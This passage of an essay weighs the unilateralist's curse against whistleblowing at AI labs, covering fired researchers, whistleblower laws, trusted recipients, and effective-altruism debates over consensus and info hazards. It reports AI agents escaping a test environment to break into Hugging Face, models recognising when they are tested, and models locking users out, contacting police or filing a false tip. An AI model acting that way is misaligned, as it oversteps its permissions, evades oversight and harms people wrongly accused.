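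### Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo and the right to warn

In April 2024, Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on keeping advanced AI under control, and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov. The Decoder wrote that nobody outside the company knew what the two had allegedly leaked, but speculated about a recent leak concerning a reasoning system.

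In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, Aschenbrenner said he had sent a document about preparing for highly capable AI to three outside researchers for comment, after removing what he considered sensitive. He also said he had earlier warned the board that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies. OpenAI denied that it had dismissed him for raising concerns.

If his account is right, Aschenbrenner raised a concern inside the company and then asked a few knowledgeable people to check his reasoning. Both steps are remedies for the curse. OpenAI also had a legitimate worry, because an employee who decides alone which details are sensitive can be wrong, and any of the three recipients could pass the document on. A lab could address both concerns by naming outside experts whom any employee may consult and who are bound by the same duty of confidentiality.

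Kokotajlo disclosed much less. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company, although this put nearly $2 million of equity at risk. Sayidali and colleagues note that OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the agreements, and that the law would have given him little protection. His refusal revealed no secrets and preserved his right to warn the public later, so the curse gave him almost no reason to hold back. The agreement would have done much more damage to the evidence available to outsiders, who could have mistaken signers' silence for approval.

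In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them, including everyone still working at OpenAI, signed anonymously. The signatories complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

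The signatories asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a qualified independent organisation. They accepted that employees should use this process first once it existed, and should avoid releasing trade secrets unnecessarily. Until then, they wanted to remain free to report concerns publicly. Using such a process before going public largely meets De George's and Boot's conditions. It also deals with the unilateralist's curse, provided the independent organisation has enough information to disagree with the person reporting.

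### The departures of autumn 2026

Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios reported that his post said AI's own developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before 2030. The post also accused the companies of racing toward AI that improves itself, as quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. According to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he gave up his equity to leave, and he quit because of the pressure to win and the growing difficulty of monitoring AI systems. He said that models now routinely recognise when researchers are testing them.

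The post had more than 150 million views within two days. Forlini (2026) objected that it left people anxious without telling them what to do. That is a fair criticism of a campaign, but a witness need not propose a remedy. Coxon was well placed to report what insiders believed, and legislators could ask others what to do about it. The New York City Council soon invited both him and representatives of large AI companies to a hearing on 5 October, while it was considering a package of AI bills (The Straits Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, 2026). Companies that think an insider has exaggerated can use such a hearing to say so.

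David Robinson left OpenAI a few weeks after Coxon left Anthropic. He had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that AI firms need the rigour of nuclear plants and that the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He wrote that OpenAI's method of finding and fixing problems after release "guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures.

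Robinson needed little confidential information to make his argument. He pointed to OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, which was already public, and readers can judge whether trial and error suits a technology whose failures are growing. Having written safety reports for years, he knew the company's habits better than an outsider would. If he was wrong, speaking out would not have caused anything irreversible, and the same was true of Coxon.

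These departures don't count as independent judgments. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that the Hugging Face hack had contributed to Coxon's resignation, and Robinson cited the same event. Their different positions make this overlap less of a problem, though, because Robinson saw how OpenAI prepared its launches and Coxon had most recently worked for its main competitor.

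The dispute over three other OpenAI researchers is harder to judge. OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang around the end of September. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI told CBS News that an investigation had confirmed the three mishandled sensitive information (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

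The researchers deny it. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack, which OpenAI had allowed METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine using internal records. Korbak, the technical contact for that work, wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally and without details, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups. He insisted he had never shared its intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to that inbox for work, and the IT department had failed to revoke it.

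OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their dealings with the outside evaluators. A research leader wrote in an internal memo that the company "strongly" agreed with their recommendations and does not dismiss people for raising concerns. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reported that the company also called their conduct a "significant breach of trust".

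Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing the evidence, and OpenAI has a real interest in protecting sensitive information even from friendly recipients. But by both the researchers' and the company's accounts, talking to an evaluator whom the lab had invited in, one of the safer forms of disclosure, carried a risk that employees could not foresee. Wang concluded that anyone who works closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". If colleagues believe her, they will tell evaluators less, whatever the real reason for the firings was. OpenAI could reduce that effect by putting the rules for such conversations in writing and letting an independent person review the evidence in the three cases.

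### What the law protects

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or managers. It also requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments reduced the number of people the law covers. The final version protects employees whose jobs involve assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another role who discovered a danger might have no protection.

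The danger must also be catastrophic, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An employee who foresaw that an OpenAI agent would escape its test environment and break into Hugging Face would have struggled to show that the danger met this threshold. The law also gives no special protection to a public essay like Robinson's or to a conversation with a private evaluator such as METR.

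Since August 2026, the European Union's existing whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. The EU's AI Office had already opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. The directive allows people to report within their organisation or go directly to the authorities. It protects people who go public only in certain cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time, the public is in imminent danger, or reporting to the authorities would risk retaliation. The directive thus sets a higher bar for public disclosure, which is harder to undo. However, most employees of frontier labs work in the United States, and the directive covers breaches of law more clearly than dangers that no law yet prohibits.

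In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley's proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to national security or public health or safety, even if nobody has broken the law. Federal law has used that standard for government employees for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not required a catastrophe to meet it. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress had not passed either proposal by late August. Existing protections for private-sector workers depend on the type of wrongdoing, and most states protect only reports of lawbreaking.

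A lower threshold for reports to government will produce more false alarms, but that is acceptable if officials check each report before anything irreversible happens. The curse justifies a higher threshold for people whose own act would settle the outcome. Someone reporting to an official who will weigh the evidence should instead give an honest estimate, however uncertain, because withholding it would deprive the official of useful information.

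### How a trusted recipient helps

A trusted recipient is a person or body that can receive secrets safely and judge what to do with them. Its effect is easiest to see with the 20 employees who are each right 75% of the time, assuming fear holds none of them back.

- If each publishes whenever their own analysis favours it, a harmful disclosure happens 99.7% of the time.
- If each instead goes to the same recipient, who is no more accurate than they are and decides alone, it happens 25% of the time. A beneficial disclosure then happens 75% of the time.
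- If the recipient asks all 20 in confidence and goes ahead only when more than half are in favour, a harmful disclosure happens 0.4% of the time and a beneficial one 98.6%.

The last figures are too optimistic for a real lab, where colleagues share many of their errors, so the recipient should also seek evidence from outside the group. Even so, the comparison shows that a recipient does the most good by collecting the views of people who have not come forward. The recipient can do this only if those people trust the promise of confidentiality.

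The people an insider turns to can fail to act well. The members of Congress Ellsberg approached had a legitimate claim to judge the government's conduct but were unwilling to publish, and the executive branch could hardly investigate itself impartially. An AI regulator might be too slow, know too little about the technology, or want the dangerous capability for its own government. If a recipient does not act, the insider should ask whether they considered the evidence and disagreed or merely avoided a difficult decision, because a considered refusal is much stronger evidence against disclosure than an evasion.

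Giving outside evaluators regular access to a lab can make some leaks unnecessary. METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's records openly, and their report revealed how large the Hugging Face attack was and how badly the agents had behaved. They called their investigation brief, and many people in AI safety want evaluators to have wider access. If evaluators can regularly question employees, a worried employee only has to answer truthfully. This only works if the lab can't punish people for their answers, as the three fired researchers say OpenAI did.

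### AI systems that report people

AI systems can also disclose information, because companies now let them read files, send emails and use websites. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 would sometimes lock users out of systems or email journalists and the police in tests that gave it such access, evidence of serious wrongdoing and instructions to act boldly. Anthropic thought this might be appropriate in principle but warned that the model could intervene wrongly if users gave it incomplete or misleading information.

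Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its models to behave. Anthropic accepts that a model might in principle be right to report severe human misconduct to outsiders without permission, after exhausting other options, but for now it wants Claude to treat this as basically ruled out. Its reasons are that the model's judgment is not yet good enough, mistakes could do great harm, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. Claude should instead raise its concerns with the people it is working for or decline to continue, and it may use a reporting channel that someone with the authority to do so has approved.

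The constitution also explains how Claude's position differs from a human employee's. Claude often sees only part of a situation and may be unable to check a claim or consult a colleague. Someone may have forged evidence to provoke it, and its mistakes can recur across many conversations.

A model decides whether to report many times over, so even a low error rate can produce many false reports. Suppose a model handles 10 million conversations and one in 100,000 involves a serious crime. If it reports 90% of the real cases and wrongly reports one innocent conversation in a thousand, it will send 90 correct reports and about 10,000 false ones. More than 99% of the people it reports will be innocent, even though it judges individual conversations more accurately than most people could. A second opinion from another copy of the model would help little, since Li and Hai found that repeated runs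 of one model make nearly identical errors.

The rule has a drawback, because an AI system may be the only witness to a fraud by the person instructing it. Raising the concern with that person would achieve nothing and might help them hide the evidence. An approved channel to someone independent, such as a company's auditors, would deal with this better than letting the model choose a recipient. A human could investigate each report before anyone made an accusation.

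In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. In one real example of a mistaken report, Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site in July. Fortune reported in October that the police had marked the tip as spam. The police called the two-month delay before Anthropic detected and reported the incident "unacceptable". Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

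The false tip shows how easily a model with internet access can send the authorities an accusation, though it was not whistleblowing, since the model had no wrongdoing to reveal. The spam filter or officer that dismissed the tip acted as the recipient's check, and it did little harm. Thousands of plausible false tips would be much harder to dismiss, and officers who got used to ignoring them might also ignore a true tip from a person.

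## The charge that the argument enforces conformity

People who hold back because of the unilateralist's curse give something up for the common good. Critics object that others can exploit this willingness by invoking the curse against acts and opinions they dislike. Much of the criticism comes from inside effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. Its donors have paid for much of the research on preventing human extinction, and its members often warn one another about the curse.

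### Warnings that name no harm

Some critics complain that people cite the curse instead of explaining what would go wrong. Anyone can raise it against a newsletter or a new charity as easily as against a dangerous paper. They add that acting alone does more good than harm in most areas, and that where caution matters, as with weapons, people already know the dangers.

The complaint is right that the curse establishes little by itself, because nobody can tell from the number of people able to do something whether doing it would be harmful. The curse is a reason to discount a favourable estimate of an act's value, and the right discount depends on how common harmful acts are in the field and how much damage they do.

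In the earlier model, whether people should defer to a single decider depends on how bad the harmful opportunities are. Suppose 90% of the opportunities in a field are worth +1 and the rest are worth −1. Five people who each act on their own estimate gain an average of 0.84 per opportunity, compared with 0.74 if one of them decides for all, so telling them to leave decisions to one person would make things worse. But if the harmful opportunities were worth −10 and were just as easy to misjudge, the five would gain only 0.32, compared with 0.60 for the single decider. Someone who invokes the curse without describing the harm leaves out the difference between these two cases.

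The critics are less convincing when they say that people already understand the dangers that call for caution. AI researchers could not agree whether GPT-2 was dangerous at all, and when a field is that divided, a general reason for caution adds something to the specific arguments. It does not replace them, since Connor Leahy withheld his copy of GPT-2 only after hearing a specific argument.

A warning about the unilateralist's curse should count for more when it comes from a colleague who has studied the plan. That colleague is also giving an unfavourable opinion of the plan, which is evidence against it. A colleague who has not studied the plan offers only a general point that the planner could already have allowed for.

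### One opinion counted many times

Appeals to the curse often rely on what most people in a field think, but a majority is strong evidence only if its members reached their views separately. Suppose 90 of 100 researchers oppose publishing a paper because one respected figure does, and that figure is right 90% of the time. The other ten are each right only 60% of the time, but they have studied the question for themselves and all favour publication.

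If the odds start even, the 90 opponents, who count as one opinion, move them to 9 to 1 against publishing. The ten supporters each multiply the odds in favour by 1.5, or by about 58 in total. That makes the odds more than 6 to 1 in favour, so the small minority is probably right.

This depends on the ten agreeing. If three of them sided with the respected figure, the odds would be almost 2 to 1 against publishing. Dissenters can also copy one another, and ten people who read the same blog may count as only one independent opinion. Anyone who cites a minority as evidence has to show that its members are independent, as they would for a majority.

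Similarly, Bostrom and colleagues expect a majority vote to reduce a group's bias only if its members' biases are at least partly independent. *Doing EA Better* (2023), an anonymous post by about ten members of effective altruism, argues that the movement falls short of this, describing members who have similar backgrounds and education, read the same few authors, and trust a few leaders too much.

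The ten acknowledge that much of the evidence for this is what they saw themselves. They also report reaching most of their criticisms separately before finding that others agreed, which makes their agreement more informative than a petition. But most of them work on existential risk, so they probably share some of the blind spots they describe.

They recommend the Delphi method, in which experts share anonymous estimates and reasons over several rounds. If the 100 researchers gave their estimates before the respected figure spoke, the 90 opponents might turn out to hold many different opinions.

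### A $30 million grant and the rule for small projects

Sempere (2024), in *Unflattering aspects of Effective Altruism*, accuses the movement's leaders of applying the rule only to other people. He writes that when he wants to try something risky on his own, he has to beware of the curse and "build consensus". Yet Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, and he suspects he would be expected to accept this as good judgment or as none of his business.

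Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Sempere estimates that it directs about 90% of the movement's funding. It gave $450 million in 2021, and he guesses that all other donors together gave less than $45 million.

Open Philanthropy (2017) published its reasons for granting OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's executive director, joined OpenAI's board. The foundation expected most of the grant's benefit to come from influencing OpenAI's approach to safety, and thought OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important if AI transformed the world within 20 years.

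Open Philanthropy talked to safety organisations, AI labs and its own technical advisers before deciding, though it did not report what they advised. Two of the advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were OpenAI researchers who lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The foundation disclosed these ties, which lets outsiders discount the advice, but the decision still lacked independent judgment.

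Some outsiders objected at once. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that the grant was larger than the foundation's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that OpenAI was mainly gaining an endorsement as a safety project. Fowler, in *Stephen Fowler's Shortform*, later argued that people who face no consequences for terrible decisions have too little reason to avoid them. He wanted independent outsiders to re-examine other major decisions by the people involved, including Karnofsky and Christiano.

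Eric Neyman defended the foundation against the charge of hypocrisy when NunoSempere (2024) shared *Unflattering aspects of Effective Altruism* on the Effective Altruism Forum. Neyman imagines a button that would make all mosquitoes disappear. If 1,000 thoughtful people each have such a button, anyone tempted to press it should ask why the other 999 have not, but someone with the only button has no such evidence. In 2017 Moskovitz was perhaps the only billionaire who gave in this way, so Neyman thinks the curse did not apply to the grant. It would apply to someone starting an inflammatory campaign group that many others could have started.

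Neyman is right about the curse, but his argument does not remove a sole decider's reason to consult others. Suppose each person misjudges the button 1% of the time. If 1,000 people can each press it alone, someone will almost certainly press it by mistake. A sole decider makes the mistake 1% of the time, but only about 0.03% of the time after asking two equally good, independent judges and following the majority.

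Sempere's complaint is therefore fair if people mention the curse whenever a project is small and unofficial but forget about consultation when a project is large and comes from the top. Many people might be able to start a newsletter or a workshop, but a bad one does little lasting damage. Support for a leading AI lab is much harder to reverse. OpenAI's foundation now holds 26% of the company's business, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* puts the foundation's value, most of which comes from that stake, at roughly $130 billion. This does not show that the grant was a mistake, because OpenAI had other large sources of money in 2017 and outsiders can see little of what a board member achieves.

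The forum user JWS also objected to Sempere's wording, which seemed to accuse leaders of deliberately using such warnings to keep control. Another user, Arepo, replied that the passage was about the gap between the foundation's conduct and its professed concerns. The charge does not depend on intent, because a double standard restrains the same people whether or not anyone meant it to.

### Information hazards and scrutiny

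An appeal to the curse is hardest to challenge when the harm is secret. *Bioinfohazards* (Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, 2019), which discusses biological threats, describes how the cry of "Info hazard!" ends a discussion "by fiat". The person who raises the alarm cannot explain it, because the explanation might be dangerous too.

Mistaken alarms can easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose 5% of the topics people want to discuss are dangerous, and a cautious expert flags 90% of those and 20% of the harmless ones. Then only about 19% of the flagged topics are dangerous. In an open discussion, people would notice the mistakes and correct the expert. But if everyone drops a topic as soon as the expert flags it, the expert never learns which alarms were false.

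The best-known complaint about pressure not to publish concerns Cremer and Kemp's *Democratising Risk* (2021), which argued that existing ways of studying existential risk are not yet fit for purpose and might increase the danger. In a forum post of the same title, Cremer wrote that the paper had gone through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, about half of whom she and Kemp chose because they expected them to be sceptical. She said that the two had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it, and that some people, often senior scholars, had tried to stop publication, largely because they feared that it would offend funders. She proposed several reforms, including that the movement "stop classifying everything as info hazards".

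Funders replied that the fear was unfounded. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the movement, invited people who wanted to write such critiques to contact him about funding. A commenter from Open Philanthropy wrote that whoever had predicted the funders' anger did not speak for the foundation. The commenter also saw no danger in the paper that would have been a reason to consider withholding it. The head of EA Funds, another grantmaker, also offered to pay for critiques. A different commenter thought the paper had caused much of the hostility by making too many claims with too little argument.

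This episode is better evidence of fear than of secrecy. By Cremer's account, the people who opposed publication were worried about losing funding, not about helping terrorists. A scholar who believes that a critique will lose them a grant has a reason to keep quiet even if no funder would punish them. *Doing EA Better* argues that verbal assurances cannot remove this fear while a few closely connected people control most of the funding.

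The post cites a pseudonymous essay that warned about taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Sam Bankman-Fried. The essay, entered in a contest that invited criticism of the movement, won no prize. Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, then collapsed, and it emerged that he had made his money through fraud. Many good essays win no prizes, so losing does not prove that anyone suppressed this one, but the author had still thought it necessary to hide their name.

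Commenters on Cremer's post also disagreed about whether anyone should limit the spread of harmful ideas. One thought that funders have a responsibility to reduce the reach of arguments that would do harm if people believed them. Others replied that people should answer bad ideas rather than suppress them. A third view was that this is generally right, but that suppression is justified for things like instructions for untraceable poisons.

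The curse applies in full to publishing dangerous instructions, because they can do harm as soon as one malicious person reads them. An argument has to persuade people before it changes anything, and others can reply in the meantime. The curse therefore applies less to someone who criticizes a field's methods, since other people still help decide whether those methods change.

Secrecy about dangerous details can also leave room for scrutiny. A lab can withhold the method its model used in a test of biological knowledge and still publish that the model failed the test. A research group can let an outside reviewer with no stake in its reputation see what it has withheld and overrule it. It can also set an expiry date for each restriction, so that somebody has to justify extending it. Leaders who refuse all these arrangements are asking others to trust their judgment on the question in dispute.

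### Funders and gatekeepers who can say no

The principle of conformity applies to blocking an action as well as taking one, so senior scholars who try to stop a paper, or a funder whose refusal ends a project, should show the same restraint as the people whose work they would stop.

*If EA community building could be net negative, what follows*, a post written after the collapse of FTX, suggests that leaders of social movements tend to overvalue measures that increase their own control, often without realising it. A warning against acting alone increases leaders' control when they decide who counts as acting alone.

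The table applies the earlier model to funding. Each funder judges separately whether a project is worthwhile, and the project's true value is either +1 or −1.

| What a project needs | Good projects funded | Bad projects funded |
|---|---|---|
| Approval from the only funder | 84% | 16% |
| Approval from any one of five | over 99.9% | 58% |
| Approval from any two of five | 99.7% | 18% |
| Approval from any three of five | 97% | 3% |
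| Approval from all five | 42% | 0.01% |

A single dominant funder wrongly refuses about one good project in six, and its applicants have few other places to go. Five funders who each act alone would solve this problem but bring back the unilateralist's curse. Requiring two of the five to agree would reject almost no good projects and approve about as many bad ones as the single funder does. Funders who share advisers and read the same reports would do less well than these figures suggest, so five such funders would be a modest improvement on one.

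Nobody is entitled to a foundation's money, and a foundation with a limited budget turns down many projects that it thinks are good but not good enough. Unlike blocking a project, refusing to fund it is therefore almost no evidence that it would do harm. Applicants who do not hear the reason may still assume the worst, and other people may treat the refusal as a warning. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, lukeprog complained of a growing number of misconceptions about what Open Philanthropy's catastrophic risks team funds and why. A funder could prevent some such misconceptions by telling each applicant whether it had found a danger or merely preferred other projects.

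A funder that thinks a project is dangerous has a harder choice, because persuading other funders to refuse turns one opinion into a veto. It would do better to ask for their own assessments before describing its objection.

### What the defence gets right

The critics have shown that people can misuse the argument, but the curse still exists. It assumes that people share a goal, and effective altruists and AI safety researchers come closer to this than most groups. The historical mavericks whom critics admire often faced opponents with quite different goals. Colleagues who all want to prevent a catastrophe have less reason to suspect one another's motives, so they have more reason to treat one another's doubts as evidence.

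The critics also tend to choose examples in which a mistake would have been easy to correct. If Cremer and Kemp were wrong, other scholars could say so. But nobody can undo the mistake once a researcher has posted a method for evading a model's safeguards or a developer has released weights. Waiting for other people's judgment is worth more in such cases, even if some of those people are too cautious.

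Bostrom and colleagues' slogan, "comply in action, defy in thought", also allows disagreement. Someone who worries about the curse should want more open dissent, including about whether an act is dangerous.

Thought and action are harder to separate in practice, because publishing a disagreement is also an action, and it can cause a colleague to lose a grant or embarrass an organisation. If such harms were enough for the principle to apply, it would cover nearly all criticism. It is more reasonable to apply it only when the words themselves could cause serious harm before anyone could answer them. By that test, Cremer and Kemp had no reason to wait for permission.

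### Questions to ask of an appeal to the curse

Someone who hears "beware of the unilateralist's curse" can ask the person who says it five things.

1. **What harm do you expect, and how bad would it be?** A useful answer describes an outcome that could turn out not to happen. If the details are dangerous, a third person whom both sides trust can hear them in private. "People will be upset" is sometimes a real cost, but it is rarely one that justifies a veto.
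2. **How many people have judged this for themselves?** The number who agree matters less than the number who looked at the evidence before they knew what the others thought. If every objection leads back to one adviser, there is one objection.
3. **Who considered doing this and declined, and why?** A refusal counts for most when it comes from someone who studied the plan and could have carried it out. Refusals made out of courtesy, as some were with GPT-2, or out of fear or for lack of money, count for little.
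4. **Could anyone undo it?** A pilot project, a critical essay or a report to a regulator leaves time for correction. The case for waiting is much stronger for a pathogen's sequence or a model's weights.
5. **Do you accept the same rule?** Ask what would change the person's mind, and whether they would stand aside if most independent judges favoured the act. Ask too whether they consulted anyone before their own last risky decision, and whether they would let others overrule an attempt to block something. A funder who tells an applicant to build consensus should be able to say whose agreement would be enough, and should then respect it.
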